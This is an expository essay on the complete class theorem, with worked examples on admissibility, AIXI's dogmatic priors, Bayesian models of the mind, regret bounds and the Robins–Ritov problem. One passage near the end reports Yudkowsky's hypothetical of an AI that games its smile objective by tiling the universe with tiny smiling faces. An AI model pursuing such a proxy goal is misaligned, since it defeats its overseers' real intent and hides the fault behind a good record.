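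Let $a$ again be the probability of stopping after an alarm and $b$ the probability of stopping after silence. The four risks are $a$, $4(1-a)$, $b$ and $4(1-b)$. A different rule must change $a$ or $b$. Raising $a$ increases the first risk and lowering it increases the second, and $b$ affects the third and fourth in the same way. So no rule, randomised or not, dominates any other. In the original problem, the only undominated rules were those with $a = 1$ or $b = 0$, two sides of the square of possible rules.

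One prior is enough to support them all. With weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 on the four states, in the order of the table, the average risk is

$$0.4a + 0.4(1-a) + 0.4b + 0.4(1-b) = 0.8$$

for every rule. An operator with this prior thinks the test is useless. She gives a fault a probability of 1/5 after either reading, which is exactly where running and stopping have equal expected losses.

Other priors make one rule uniquely best. Under a prior with weights of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, doing the opposite of the test has an average risk of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for always stopping, 2 for always running and 2.25 for following the test. An operator with this prior thinks that the alarm sounds for 90% of sound machines and 10% of faulty ones. Each of the other three deterministic rules is also uniquely best under a prior that puts 0.45 on each of the two states where the rule has no loss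 and 0.05 on each of the other two.

So once the theorem no longer assumes likelihoods, it no longer rules anything out. To get the original problem back, we would have to require that an alarm be four times as probable as silence if the machine is faulty, and that silence be four times as probable as an alarm if the machine is sound. Those requirements are facts about the test, and they don't follow from dominance.

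### Pencils and constant estimates

The same thing happens with actions that nobody would defend. Suppose a woman sitting at her desk stabs the nearest pencil into her eye. In one possible world, unseen gods will reward her enormously if she does this on seeing her desk. Any policy that gives the stabbing a probability below 1 does worse in that world, so it doesn't dominate hers.

If stabbing does harm $H$ in ordinary worlds and has a net gain of $G$ in the world of the gods, it is optimal for her when the probability of the world of the gods is at least $H/(G+H)$. If $G$ is 1,000 times $H$, this threshold is 1/1,001. We can make up a similar world for any other action after any other observation.

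The trick extends to a whole lifetime of choices, and it works for any deterministic procedure that prescribes an action after every possible history. Suppose an agent believes that the universe will end after step $N$ with probability $2^{-N}$, and that the agent will then receive a reward if its last action was the prescribed one, and nothing otherwise. Every step might be the last, so following the procedure is the only optimal policy.

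Suppose a statistician takes 100 readings of a quantity $\theta$, with independent bell-curve errors of variance 1, but ignores them and always answers 5. Her risk under squared error is $(\theta - 5)^2$, which is zero if $\theta$ is 5. Any rule that gives another answer with positive probability when $\theta$ is 5 has a positive risk there, so always answering 5 is admissible. The average of the readings has a risk of 0.01 for every $\theta$, so the constant answer beats it only if $\theta$ is between 4.9 and 5.1. If $\theta$ is 8, the constant answer has 900 times the risk of the average.

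Spanos (2016), in *Why the Decision-Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference*, argues that admissibility is useless even as a minimum standard. His example is an estimator that always answers 7,405,926. This estimator is admissible, but the sample median is not, because the average dominates it under squared error. He adds that the median would be optimal under absolute error. With bell-curve errors, however, the average still does better. He would rather require an estimator to converge on the true value as the data grow without limit.

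The only prior that supports always answering 5 is certainty that $\theta$ is 5. Requiring the prior to give every interval on the number line some positive probability excludes that rule, but still allows rules that largely ignore the data. For example, a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.01 meets the requirement, but if the 100 readings average 8, the Bayes-optimal estimate is only about 5.03.

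### Every policy is Pareto optimal for AIXI

This problem has come up in the theory of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI interacts with an unknown environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI gives every computable environment positive prior probability and maximises expected future reward, with later rewards discounted. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that a policy of this kind is Pareto optimal, or undominated, with environments as the states. The proof is the usual one for full-support priors. Hutter called Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal.

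Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every other policy meets the condition too. Suppose a policy $\tilde\pi$ dominated a policy $\pi$. Then there is a history after which the two first take different actions. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever to any other. In this environment $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, so $\tilde\pi$ can't dominate it. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments" because they prevent other policies from dominating $\pi$. As in the four-state machine problem, the state that prevents dominance may differ from one rival to another.

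The environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because it has to store only one history and one action. It also has only finitely many internal states, so the result holds for much smaller classes than the set of all computable environments.

Leike and Hutter also construct priors that correspond to the two kinds of weights in the machine problem. Their *indifference prior* makes all policies optimal for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps. With two possible actions per step, it works as if a random string of $m$ bits decided at each step whether to swap the two actions before they reached the environment. Every string is equally probable, so the agent's choices don't affect what it expects to happen.

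Their *dogmatic prior* keeps the agent following a chosen computable policy $\pi$. It gives most of its weight to an environment that looks normal while the agent follows $\pi$ but gives a reward of 0 forever after any deviation. Suppose the remaining weight is distributed so that the agent's probability for this environment stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Deviating then has an expected value of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, because it can earn reward only if the agent is in a different environment. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent will follow $\pi$ as long as it expects an average future reward above 0.01 from doing so.

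These priors have full support over the computable environments, so the trouble doesn't come from probabilities of zero. Evidence doesn't fix it either. While the agent follows $\pi$, the threatening environment produces the same observations as the normal mixture, and the agent never tests the threat. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only one bit in three right, although random guessing would get half. (If AIXI cares only about the next reward, the threat has no force and it does succeed at prediction.)

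A predictor that takes no actions is in a better position than an agent whose actions can keep it from ever seeing the evidence that would correct it. When the predictor uses a universal prior to predict a computable sequence, the number of errors it makes has a finite bound, and changing the programming language that defines the prior changes the relevant measure of complexity by only a constant.

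Leike and Hutter conclude that no optimality result for AIXI is both non-trivial and independent of the choice of prior. Only one of the standards they list excludes some policies and is still one that an agent can meet in every computable environment. It requires the agent's average shortfall from the best attainable value to go to zero over time. AIXI doesn't meet it. An agent that explores more can, but only by taking actions it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward. An agent can even meet the standard by walking into a trap, since nothing it does there could improve its prospects.

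### Changing the loss

All these examples vary the prior and keep the loss fixed. Varying the loss makes it even easier to call a rule optimal. If all actions have the same loss in each state, every rule is Bayes-optimal for every prior. A less extreme change can leave only one optimal rule. Suppose the machine operator is a saboteur who loses 1 whenever she runs a sound machine or stops a faulty one. With the original test and a prior probability of 1/2 for a fault, her only optimal rule is to do the opposite of what the test indicates.

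Spanos gives the example of a manufacturer whose buyer checks only the first and last boxes of an order. The manufacturer can call the average of those two boxes the best estimate of quality, however many boxes there are, because only those two affect his losses. (The formula Spanos gives for this loss doesn't contain the estimate at all, so taken literally it makes every estimate equally good.)

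Freedom to choose the loss is a weaker objection to the theorem than freedom to choose the prior. Wald's theorem holds the loss fixed, so changing the loss changes the problem. But the theorem guarantees a supporting prior for every admissible rule, with no limit on how strange that prior may be.

If the states and losses are fixed, some behaviour is not optimal under any prior. Suppose an operator stops her machine and also breaks a window, which adds 1 to her loss in every state. No prior over those states makes this optimal. To make it optimal, we would have to change her losses, for example by saying that she enjoys breaking windows, or add a state in which breaking the window lowers her loss.

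Someone who has to infer both beliefs and goals from behaviour alone can vary both to fit what they observe. The operator who does the opposite of what the test indicates may think that the alarm works backwards, or she may want an accident.

### Bayesian models of the mind

Psychologists and neuroscientists are often in that observer's position, and some of them cite the complete class theorem. Many of those who cite it work on *active inference*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The theory describes an organism as having a model of the world and acting so that its observations fit the model's predictions.

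*What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) replaces rewards and costs with prior beliefs about which states the agent will occupy, so the prior also serves as the loss function. An agent we would normally describe as wanting food instead expects to be fed, and acts to make that happen. Because such a prior includes what the agent wants, it is easier to find one that fits the agent's behaviour than to find a set of beliefs about the world that does.

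In one version of the theorem, any admissible decision rule is Bayes-optimal for at least one pair of a prior and a cost function, and the pair need not be unique. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (2022) also keeps the word "admissible", and concludes that a neural network whose activity and connections minimise a cost function can be viewed as performing Bayesian inference under some model of the world.

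Other versions drop the condition. *Computational psychiatry* (2022) states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some priors make the behaviour Bayes-optimal, and Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) make a similar claim. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* (2023) applies the claim to pathological behaviour, which it explains as sound inference from a bad prior.

Without "admissible", the statement is false for the original machine problem, because the losses and the test's reliability are fixed and no prior supports doing the opposite of what the test indicates. The statement becomes true if the prior also covers how the test works, as in the four-state version, or more generally what each action leads to. But then every behaviour has a supporting prior, so finding one doesn't show anything special about a particular patient or network. *Observing the Observer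 (I)* (2010) lets both the prior and the loss vary, and its version is trivially true because the loss could be constant.

*Computational psychiatry* concedes that the theorem could seem to justify any Bayesian "just so" story. It defends the theorem as a practical tool, because if each patient's behaviour fits some prior, clinicians can describe patients by their priors. But many priors may fit the same patient. In simulations of a demanding mental task, *Cognitive effort and active inference* (2023) found that different combinations of prior beliefs produced the same behaviour. Researchers can get a single answer by assuming in advance which combinations are plausible, but that answer may be wrong.

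A patient's inference may also be faulty. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* (2014) calls this difficulty an "embarrassment of Bayesian riches". Any behaviour can be explained as optimal inference under some set of priors and utilities, yet some behaviour, such as that caused by dementia or drug-induced psychosis, surely comes from faulty inference. The theorem gives no way to distinguish optimal from faulty inference. An operator who runs the machine after an alarm may distrust the alarm or may have reasoned badly, and in the four-state problem some prior fits her choice either way.

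The phrase "just so", from Kipling's fanciful tales of how animals got their features, had already been used in a dispute in psychology. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis argued that researchers could adjust priors, likelihoods and utilities after the fact until almost any behaviour looked close to optimal. They accepted Bayesian statistics but objected to its use as a theory of the mind.

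One of their examples shows how freely a prior can be chosen. Moving objects seem slower when contrast is low, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. A Bayesian model from 2002 explained this with a prior belief that things tend to move slowly, which has more influence when the visual evidence is poor. The model's designers said they had no direct evidence for that prior. Later experiments found that fast objects often seem faster at low contrast. Two defenders of the model replied that it could fit such data with a prior that rises again at high speeds.

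Another example concerns the utility function. Football goalkeepers would save more penalties if they waited to see where the ball was going, but they usually jump early. One study explained this as optimal by assuming that goalkeepers feel worse about conceding a goal if they stood still. Bowers and Davis admit that this is plausible, but if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too, with a utility function that counted only goals.

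Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the aim is rarely to show that people are optimal. They treat a Bayesian model as a hypothesis about which problem people are solving. If the model's solution closely matches people's behaviour, it may explain why they behave as they do. The match doesn't imply that people calculate the solution, just as aerodynamics helps to explain how birds fly without describing their bones and muscles. Griffiths and colleagues therefore claim little more about mental processes than someone who offers only an as-if representation.

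They argue that experiments can refute a particular Bayesian model but not the Bayesian framework in general, and they think the same is true of the germ theory of disease and of evolution by natural selection. They deny that Bayesian models have more adjustable parts than other models of the mind, and add that the assumptions of Bayesian models are easier to see. Researchers can also measure a prior independently. In one study of everyday predictions, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum collected data on how the relevant quantities were distributed and derived the model's predictions from that.

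In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) said they had never claimed that Bayesian models had more free parameters than their rivals. They argued that another set of priors and likelihoods would probably fit just as well, so a good fit is weak evidence for the set the researchers happened to choose. In *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, Marcus and Davis (2013) also criticised after-the-fact choices in such models.

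The reply works for models whose priors come from independent measurements, because those models could have failed. It doesn't work for the slow-speed prior, which researchers chose to fit the illusion and were ready to change when the data changed. It also doesn't help anyone who cites the complete class theorem as evidence that minds are Bayesian, since under the theorem there is a prior to fit any admissible behaviour. *Observing the Observer (I)* suggests a better test: fit Bayesian and non-Bayesian models, such as a minimax one, to the same behaviour and compare how well the data support each.

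### Problems in which dominance excludes a great deal

A defender of the theorem can reply that unlimited lists of states are unusual, and that the requirement to avoid dominated rules is demanding in many ordinary problems. In Stein's paradox, this requirement excluded the standard way of estimating three or more quantities, which statisticians had used for generations.

The theorem can also exclude almost every rule. Suppose the machine has ten sensors, each as reliable as the original test, with independent errors. There are $2^{1024}$ deterministic rules. For any prior that allows both states, the probability of a fault depends only on how many alarms sound, and it rises with that number. Every admissible rule has a supporting prior, so every admissible rule must stop the machine above some number of alarms and run it below that number, but may do anything at exactly that number. Only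 about $2^{252}$ deterministic rules fit this description, fewer than one in $10^{232}$. Nearly all of them differ only in how they treat the 252 possible readings with exactly five alarms.

The theorem rules out decision rules here only because the reliability of the sensors is known. If each state instead specified the machine's condition and all ten readings, with nothing assumed about how they were connected, all $2^{1024}$ rules would be undominated.

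Dominance can still exclude rules in that setting if the agent has to divide something that carries a loss, such as stopping a machine, between several uses. Suppose again that the machine has two jobs, and that running it with a fault loses 4 on the first and 8 on the second. Stopping a sound machine loses 1 on either job. Let the state include the test's reading, so that the operator's beliefs about the test are unrestricted. If the test is silent, she might plan to stop the machine for the first job and run it for the second, which loses 1 if the machine is sound and 8 if it is faulty. Stopping it for the second job instead also loses 1 if the machine is sound, but only 4 if it is faulty, so this dominates her plan whatever she believes about the test.

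The same comparison applies after an alarm. After each reading, the operator can stop the machine for neither job, only the first, only the second, or both, which gives 16 deterministic rules. Dominance excludes every rule that ever stops it only for the first job, and leaves nine. It also excludes her earlier plan of using a separate minimax rule for each job. After silence, that plan stops the machine with probability 0.375 for the first job and about 0.583 for the second. If she instead never stops it then for the first job and stops it with probability 0.958 for the second, her expected loss is the same if the machine is sound and falls from 5.83 to 4.33 if it is faulty.

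These exclusions require her to use her stoppages where they prevent the most loss. They don't require her to learn from the test, because stopping for both jobs after silence and for neither after an alarm is still among the nine. The exclusions also depend on her knowing the stakes. If there might be a state in which a fault would cause a loss of 8 on the first job and 4 on the second, stopping only for the first is undominated again.

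## What has to be added before the theorem says something definite?

Knowing the reliability of the ten sensors let the operator exclude almost every rule. The theorem can also have more definite implications if one prior has to cover many choices, if the prior is restricted, or if there is a second standard for choosing among admissible rules.

### Known likelihoods

Suppose a forecaster has seen $n$ tosses of a coin, $S$ of which landed heads, and must give a probability of heads for the next toss. Her loss is the *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual result. If she forecasts 0.5, her loss is about 0.69 either way. If she forecasts 0, her loss is zero if the coin lands tails and infinite if it lands heads.

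The obvious forecast is the observed frequency, $S/n$. In *Bayes with No Shame*, Polson and Zantedeschi show that it is dominated if the tosses are independent and heads always has the same probability $\theta$, strictly between 0 and 1. A better forecast is

$$\frac{S + \tfrac12}{n + 1},$$

which is Bayes-optimal for a prior that treats heads and tails alike and puts extra weight on values of $\theta$ near 0 and 1.

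With two tosses and $\theta = 0.3$, both tosses land tails with probability 0.49, and the observed frequency is then 0. The next toss may still land heads, so the forecaster's risk is infinite. The other rule forecasts 1/6, 1/2 or 5/6 after zero, one or two heads, with expected losses of 0.665, 0.693 and 1.309. Weighting these by their probabilities of 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09 gives a risk of 0.735.

The risk of $S/n$ is infinite for every $\theta$ and every number of tosses, because the tosses could all land the same way. With 100 tosses and $\theta = 0.3$, the probability of that is about 3 in $10^{16}$. Polson and Zantedeschi also ran simulations in which they replaced forecasts of 0 and 1 with 0.000001 and 0.999999. After five tosses the average losses were 1.286 for the adjusted frequency and 0.694 for the Bayesian forecast, but after 50 tosses the two averages agreed to three decimal places.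 For long sequences, then, the dominance depends on an event that will almost certainly never happen in practice.

The result also gives the Bayesian forecast less support than it seems to, because every rule with finite risk in all states dominates $S/n$, including the rule of always forecasting 0.5. After two tosses with $\theta = 0.3$, that rule has a lower risk than the Bayesian forecast, 0.693 against 0.735.

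Even this much depends on the likelihoods. As with the machine's test, $S/n$ would be undominated if the state specified the result of every toss, including the next one.

### One prior for many choices

A forecaster who announces the observed frequency is consistent in one sense, because she cannot predict which way her forecasts will drift. If 3 of 10 tosses landed heads, she announces 0.3. If she believes that figure, she expects her next forecast to be $(3 + 0.3)/11$, which is also 0.3. Her rule is nevertheless dominated. Polson and Zantedeschi add that a forecaster may be undominated at every sample size while relying on a different prior each time.

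Someone who keeps one prior and updates it by Bayes' theorem also never expects her probability to drift. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this into a test that an observer can apply without knowing what she has learned. Let $\pi_t$ be her probability for some event at time $t$. They measure her uncertainty by $\pi_t(1 - \pi_t)$ and the movement of her belief by the squared change. Since her expected probability tomorrow equals her probability today,

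$$E\big[(\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t)^2\big] = E[\pi_{t+1}^2] - \pi_t^2 = \pi_t(1-\pi_t) - E\big[\pi_{t+1}(1-\pi_{t+1})\big].$$

Expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Suppose she watches two tosses of a fair coin and the event is that both land heads. Her probability starts at 1/4. If the first toss lands tails, her probability falls to 0 and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If the first toss lands heads, her probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4.

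A person who keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain fails the test. If she starts at 1/2, her initial uncertainty is 1/4, so the probability of a total movement above 5 can't exceed 5%, because otherwise the average movement would be more than 1/4. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.69 with a sharper argument. They also applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Prices in a large sports betting market nearly passed the test.

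A person can fail the test because she updates badly or because her prior is inaccurate, since the expectations in the formula are her own. Suppose she thinks both tosses are fair, but in fact the first always lands heads and the second always lands tails. Her belief then moves by 5/16 every time and her uncertainty falls by only 3/16, although she applies Bayes' theorem correctly.

It also needs a scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if she reports only her expected value for some quantity, such as next year's inflation, and the observer doesn't know how far that quantity could vary, no sequence of reports is too erratic for a Bayesian. Repeated swings between 0.01 and 0.99 would be very surprising if the quantity had to be 0 or 1, but could be quite normal if it might be anything from −1,000 to 1,000.

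Actions are harder to interpret than stated probabilities. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* gives the example of a chief executive who can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. The project returns 4 if she completes both rounds and conditions are good.

| Choice | Conditions good | Conditions bad |
|---|---|---|
| Don't invest | 0 | 0 |
| Invest, then pull back | −1 | −1 |
| Invest in both rounds | 2 | −2 |

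An executive who invests and then pulls back would have done better in either state by not investing. This does not make her initial choice dominated, because she chose a plan that depended on news. If she assigned a probability of 1/2 to good conditions and expected to learn the truth before the second round, investing with the option to pull back was worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

Any single history of choices in this example is consistent with some prior and some sequence of news, but the choices of a large group of firms may not be. Continuing gains at most 2 and pulling back loses 1, so the first investment is worthwhile only if the executive expects to continue at least one time in three. If more than two-thirds of a large group of such firms invest and then pull back, no combination of prior and pattern of news can explain their choices.

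Sometimes one history is enough to show that a choice makes no sense. Suppose a firm must pick one of two technologies and will earn 5 if it picks the right one and 3 otherwise. Waiting a period multiplies its earnings by $\delta$, so a firm that waits gets at most $5\delta$. A firm that tosses a coin immediately expects 4 whichever technology is right. Waiting therefore makes no sense if $\delta$ is below 0.8. If $\delta$ is 0.8 or above, a firm that thinks the technologies equally promising and expects to learn which is right can reasonably wait. Both results assume that the observer knows the payoffs.

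Observers learn more when people say what each option is worth to them. In *What were you thinking?*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2022) consider a fund manager who must justify her valuations of three assets. The first pays 1 in one state and nothing in the other, the second does the reverse, and the third pays 0.4 in both. If she values each at 0.4, no single prior can justify her valuations, because the first two together always pay 1 and so their values would have to sum to 1. She can justify them with a set of priors in which the probability of the first state ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, if she values each asset at its lowest expected payoff across the set.

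For a manager with one prior, the general condition is that no combination of purchases and sales at her own valuations is certain to lose money. This rules out some lists of valuations, but she can still name any prior that fits hers.

### Restricting the prior

One way to exclude strange priors is to favour simple hypotheses, for example by giving a hypothesis a weight of $2^{-L}$ if the shortest program that describes it has $L$ bits. When the list of hypotheses is infinite, some must get more weight than others, because weights that add up to 1 must shrink towards 0 along the list. But this doesn't determine which hypotheses get more weight. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors are simplicity priors for perversely chosen languages. Preferring ordinary languages amounts to betting that the world is simple in the terms people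 already use. That may be a good bet, but an agent can avoid dominated rules without making it.

Another proposal is to choose the prior with the greatest *entropy*, $-\sum_\theta \pi(\theta) \ln \pi(\theta)$, among those that fit what is known. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal. Suppose machines have a wear score of 0, 1 or 2, and the average score in past records is 0.5. The maximum-entropy probabilities for the three scores are about 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116.

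*A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (Steinhardt, 2014) presents maximum entropy as a minimax method, and the wear scores show why. Under log loss, forecasting the maximum entropy probabilities gives an expected loss of 0.90 for any true distribution with an average of 0.5. If those probabilities are the true ones, any other forecast has a higher expected loss, so no forecast has a lower worst case.

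This justification applies to forecasts scored by log loss, but not to decisions about running or stopping machines, where the minimax operator's supporting prior changed with the cost of a fault. The method also depends on how one divides up the states. If the operator has no information about the machine and lists two states, sound and faulty, the method gives a fault a probability of 1/2. If she lists three kinds of fault separately, the probability becomes 3/4, and she should stop every machine without looking at the test.

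People still use such priors. Scharfenaker and Foley (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Confounding Variables and Limited Information*, use entropy to handle unmeasured factors that may affect both a treatment and its outcome. They argue that conventional methods, which assume there are no such factors, overstate the certainty of their conclusions.

A third restriction is *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events she gives a probability of 70%, about 70% happen. Polson and Zantedeschi describe a forecaster who is certain that a coin lands heads with probability 0.3, so she forecasts 0.3 forever. Her rule is admissible for the same reason that always answering 5 was. If the true probability is 0.7, her expected log loss is 0.950 on every toss, compared with 0.611 for someone who knows the coin, and the gap doesn't shrink with more data.

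A Bayesian whose forecasts are badly calibrated can't discover this from her own prior. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a forum post, points out that every Bayesian expects to be well calibrated, however wrong she is. Calibration therefore has to be checked against what actually happens. It is also a weak requirement on its own. If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, always forecasting a 0.5 chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but misses the pattern.

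The same post requires a reasoner to converge on the truth as data accumulate. With finitely many hypotheses that the data can distinguish, it is enough to give the true one a positive prior probability. With infinitely many unknown quantities, this may not be enough. A theorem by Joseph Doob guarantees convergence except in a set of states with prior probability zero, but that set can be large. The post concludes that an ideal reasoner should use only well-behaved priors, and that selecting priors this way means adopting the frequentist's standard.

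### Steinhardt and Yudkowsky

Steinhardt's main objection to the theorem is that it doesn't help anyone find a good rule, whereas minimax at least provides a way to choose one. The theorem guarantees that some Bayesian rule is at least as good as yours in every state, but it doesn't identify that rule. Every "local optimum", as he puts it, is Bayesian, but many local optima are terrible. He would rather have a rule close to the best one, even if it could be improved in every state, than an unimprovable rule far from the best.

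The machine operator's rules illustrate the complaint. No rule dominates "always run", yet its risk on faulty machines is 4. Following the test but doing the opposite one time in a hundred is dominated by always following it. Its risk is 0.206 on working machines and 0.824 on faulty ones. Few operators would prefer "always run" to this dominated rule.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Bayesianism is a background theory of knowledge, not a collection of methods, and that when a frequentist method works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. He said that he understood the complete class theorem less well than the other arguments for Bayesianism, and that his view didn't rest mainly on it. Still, he thought that if every local optimum is Bayesian, something is intrinsically wrong with the answers other rules give.

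He also said he would change his mind about the theorem if Bayesian rules were better only in an unfair sense. Advice to buy the winning lottery ticket, for example, is better than any ordinary plan, but no method could produce it in advance. He didn't think Steinhardt had shown that Bayesian rules were like this, because the theorem compares rules that turn observations into actions, and the better rule is one of them.

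Yudkowsky is right that switching to a dominating rule is a real improvement, since it uses the same observations as the rule it beats and needs no luck. But this doesn't answer Steinhardt's complaint, which was about people who don't yet have a good rule. They need a way to rank admissible rules, and "close to the best" has no meaning until they choose a ranking.

### Competing with a billion advisers

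Steinhardt's preferred standard is low regret compared with a set of advisers. Suppose that before each horse race a gambler sees the bets of a billion people and then places her own, and that each bet's loss is between 0 and 1. She can guarantee to do almost as well, on average, as whichever person turns out to have done best, though her bets may still be bad if everyone is ignorant.

One method gives each of the $N$ advisers a weight of 1. Before each race, the gambler copies an adviser chosen at random in proportion to the weights. Afterwards she multiplies the weight of an adviser who lost $\ell$ by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets how fast she learns. If her own expected loss in a race is $m$, the total weight falls at least to $e^{-\eta m + \eta^2/8}$ times what it was. After $T$ races the total is still at least the weight of the best adviser. Writing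 $M$ for her total expected loss and $B$ for the best adviser's loss, we get

$$e^{-\eta B} \le N e^{-\eta M + \eta^2 T/8}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M - B \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

With the best choice of $\eta$, the right side is $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$. For a billion advisers and 1,000 races, this is about 102, or 0.10 per race. For 100,000 races it is about 1,018, or 0.01 per race. The number of advisers matters little, since with only a thousand of them the figure for 1,000 races would still be 0.06 per race.

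The proof makes no assumption about how the races turn out. The results may depend on each other, or an opponent who knows the method may set them, as long as he can't foresee the gambler's random choices. By contrast, a Bayesian is guaranteed that her rule has the lowest average risk under her prior, which is valuable to the extent that the prior is accurate.

The two approaches coincide under log loss. If $\eta$ is 1 and the advisers announce probabilities, the gambler multiplies each adviser's weight by the probability that adviser gave to the actual result, which is Bayes' theorem with an equal prior on every adviser. She announces the weighted average of their forecasts, and her total regret never exceeds $\ln N$, or about 20.7 for a billion advisers, however many races there are. Steinhardt points out that other losses lead to other ways of updating.

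A regret bound is worth little if every adviser is bad. It also limits only total regret, and a total of 1,018 allows many bad bets. Yudkowsky raised a related worry with the example of an AI that had always produced smiles by making people happy. Once it was powerful enough, it might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces instead, and its good record would have given no warning.

Steinhardt's answer was to let the system ask its programmers for guidance at a small fixed penalty, though he admitted this was only a sketch. He added that without any assumptions, we can't rule out that moving a speck of dust would destroy the universe. In his view, a Bayesian who gives that possibility a low prior probability hasn't solved the problem.

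### Good by one standard, bad by another

Another common standard is *coverage*. A method for producing 95% intervals has correct coverage if, in every state, at least 95% of the intervals contain the true value. For a reading $x$ whose error follows a bell curve with variance 1, the interval from $x - 1.96$ to $x + 1.96$ has correct coverage.

A Bayesian whose prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1 reports a shorter interval, $x/2 \pm 1.39$. It contains the true value 95% of the time, averaged over her prior. The coverage is more than 99% if the true value is 0, but only 11% if it is 4. This doesn't trouble her, because she thinks a value as large as 4 is very improbable, but it would trouble an engineer who had a part with that value and took the 95% literally.

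Polson and Zantedeschi prove a general result of this kind. They compare four standards:

- forecasts that no other forecast dominates
- measures of evidence that stay valid whenever the experimenter decides to stop
- prediction sets with guaranteed coverage and no unnecessary width
- strategies whose average loss approaches the lowest possible

For any two of these, in either order, some predictive system meets the first and fails the second.

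Most of their examples combine separate parts, such as an admissible forecast with a prediction set that is wider than necessary. They acknowledge that this can make the result look true by definition. The forecaster who always says 0.3 is a better example because it involves only one rule. That rule is admissible, yet its average loss stays well above the minimum if the coin's true probability is 0.7.

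A simulation by Polson and Zantedeschi shows why the second standard matters in practice. They tested a fair coin for fairness, using a conventional test with a 5% error rate. When they checked the results at five points and stopped at the first significant one, they wrongly rejected fairness 16.5% of the time. A test designed for continuous monitoring did so 3.1% of the time. The standards don't conflict in principle, and one system can meet several, but someone who wants a particular guarantee has to require it separately.

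### The Robins–Ritov example

James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published an example in 1997 in which natural priors lead to bad estimates although a simple method works well. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) gives a version with yes-or-no outcomes, which we can adapt to machines.

Suppose an inspector wants to know what proportion of a huge stock of machines is faulty. Each machine has a description $x$ so long that no two machines in her sample share one. Testing is expensive, so a computer decides at random whether to test each sampled machine. It chooses to test a machine with a known probability $\pi(x)$, which depends on the description in a complicated way but is never below some positive number $\delta$.

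Suppose $\pi(x)$ is 0.9 for half of the stock, and half of those machines are faulty. For the rest, $\pi(x)$ is 0.1 and one machine in ten is faulty. The true proportion of faulty machines is therefore 0.3. In a sample of 1,000, the computer tests about 450 machines of the first kind and finds about 225 faults, and tests about 50 of the second kind and finds about 5. The proportion of faults among the tested machines is about 230/500, or 0.46.

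The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* corrects for this by counting each fault $1/\pi(x)$ times:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\left(\frac{225}{0.9} + \frac{5}{0.1}\right) = 0.30.$$

In this example its typical error is about 0.03. Robins and Wasserman also give an interval that has correct coverage whatever the fault rates are. For 95% coverage with $\delta = 0.1$, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.43 for 1,000 machines and 0.043 for 100,000, however long the descriptions are.

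A Bayesian inspector doesn't know the function $\theta(x)$, the probability of a fault given the description. The likelihood of her data is a product of terms containing $\theta(x)$, for the tested machines, and terms containing $\pi(x)$. She already knows $\pi(x)$, so those terms are constants and cancel out of Bayes' theorem. Her conclusions therefore do not depend on the testing probabilities unless her prior for $\theta$ depends on $\pi$.

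If her prior treats the fault rates for different descriptions as unrelated and gives each an average of 1/2, she learns nothing about the rest from the tested machines, and her estimate stays near 0.5. If her prior treats the tested machines as equally informative about all the others, her estimate moves to about 0.46. In either case, more data of the same kind don't help as long as almost all descriptions remain untested. Robins and Ritov proved that no estimator that ignores $\pi$ can be *uniformly consistent*, which means no sample size is large enough to make it accurate for all possible fault rates and testing probabilities at once.

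The economist Christopher Sims defended the Bayesian approach. According to Robins and Wasserman, he suggested replacing each machine's data with a single number, $1/\pi(x)$ if the test found a fault and 0 otherwise, and modelling those numbers directly. This gives nearly the same answer as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. He also suggested a prior under which similar descriptions have similar fault rates.

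Robins and Wasserman reply that the second suggestion fails when descriptions have, say, 100,000 components and the sample has 1,000 machines, because the fault rates would have to be implausibly smooth. They agree that the first suggestion works, and that a prior deliberately tied to $\pi$ works too. But they call both "frequentist pursuit", because the inspector discards data or designs a prior to reach an answer she could have had more easily. They also argue that a sincere prior shouldn't depend on $\pi$ once she knows everything the person who set the testing probabilities believed about the fault rates.

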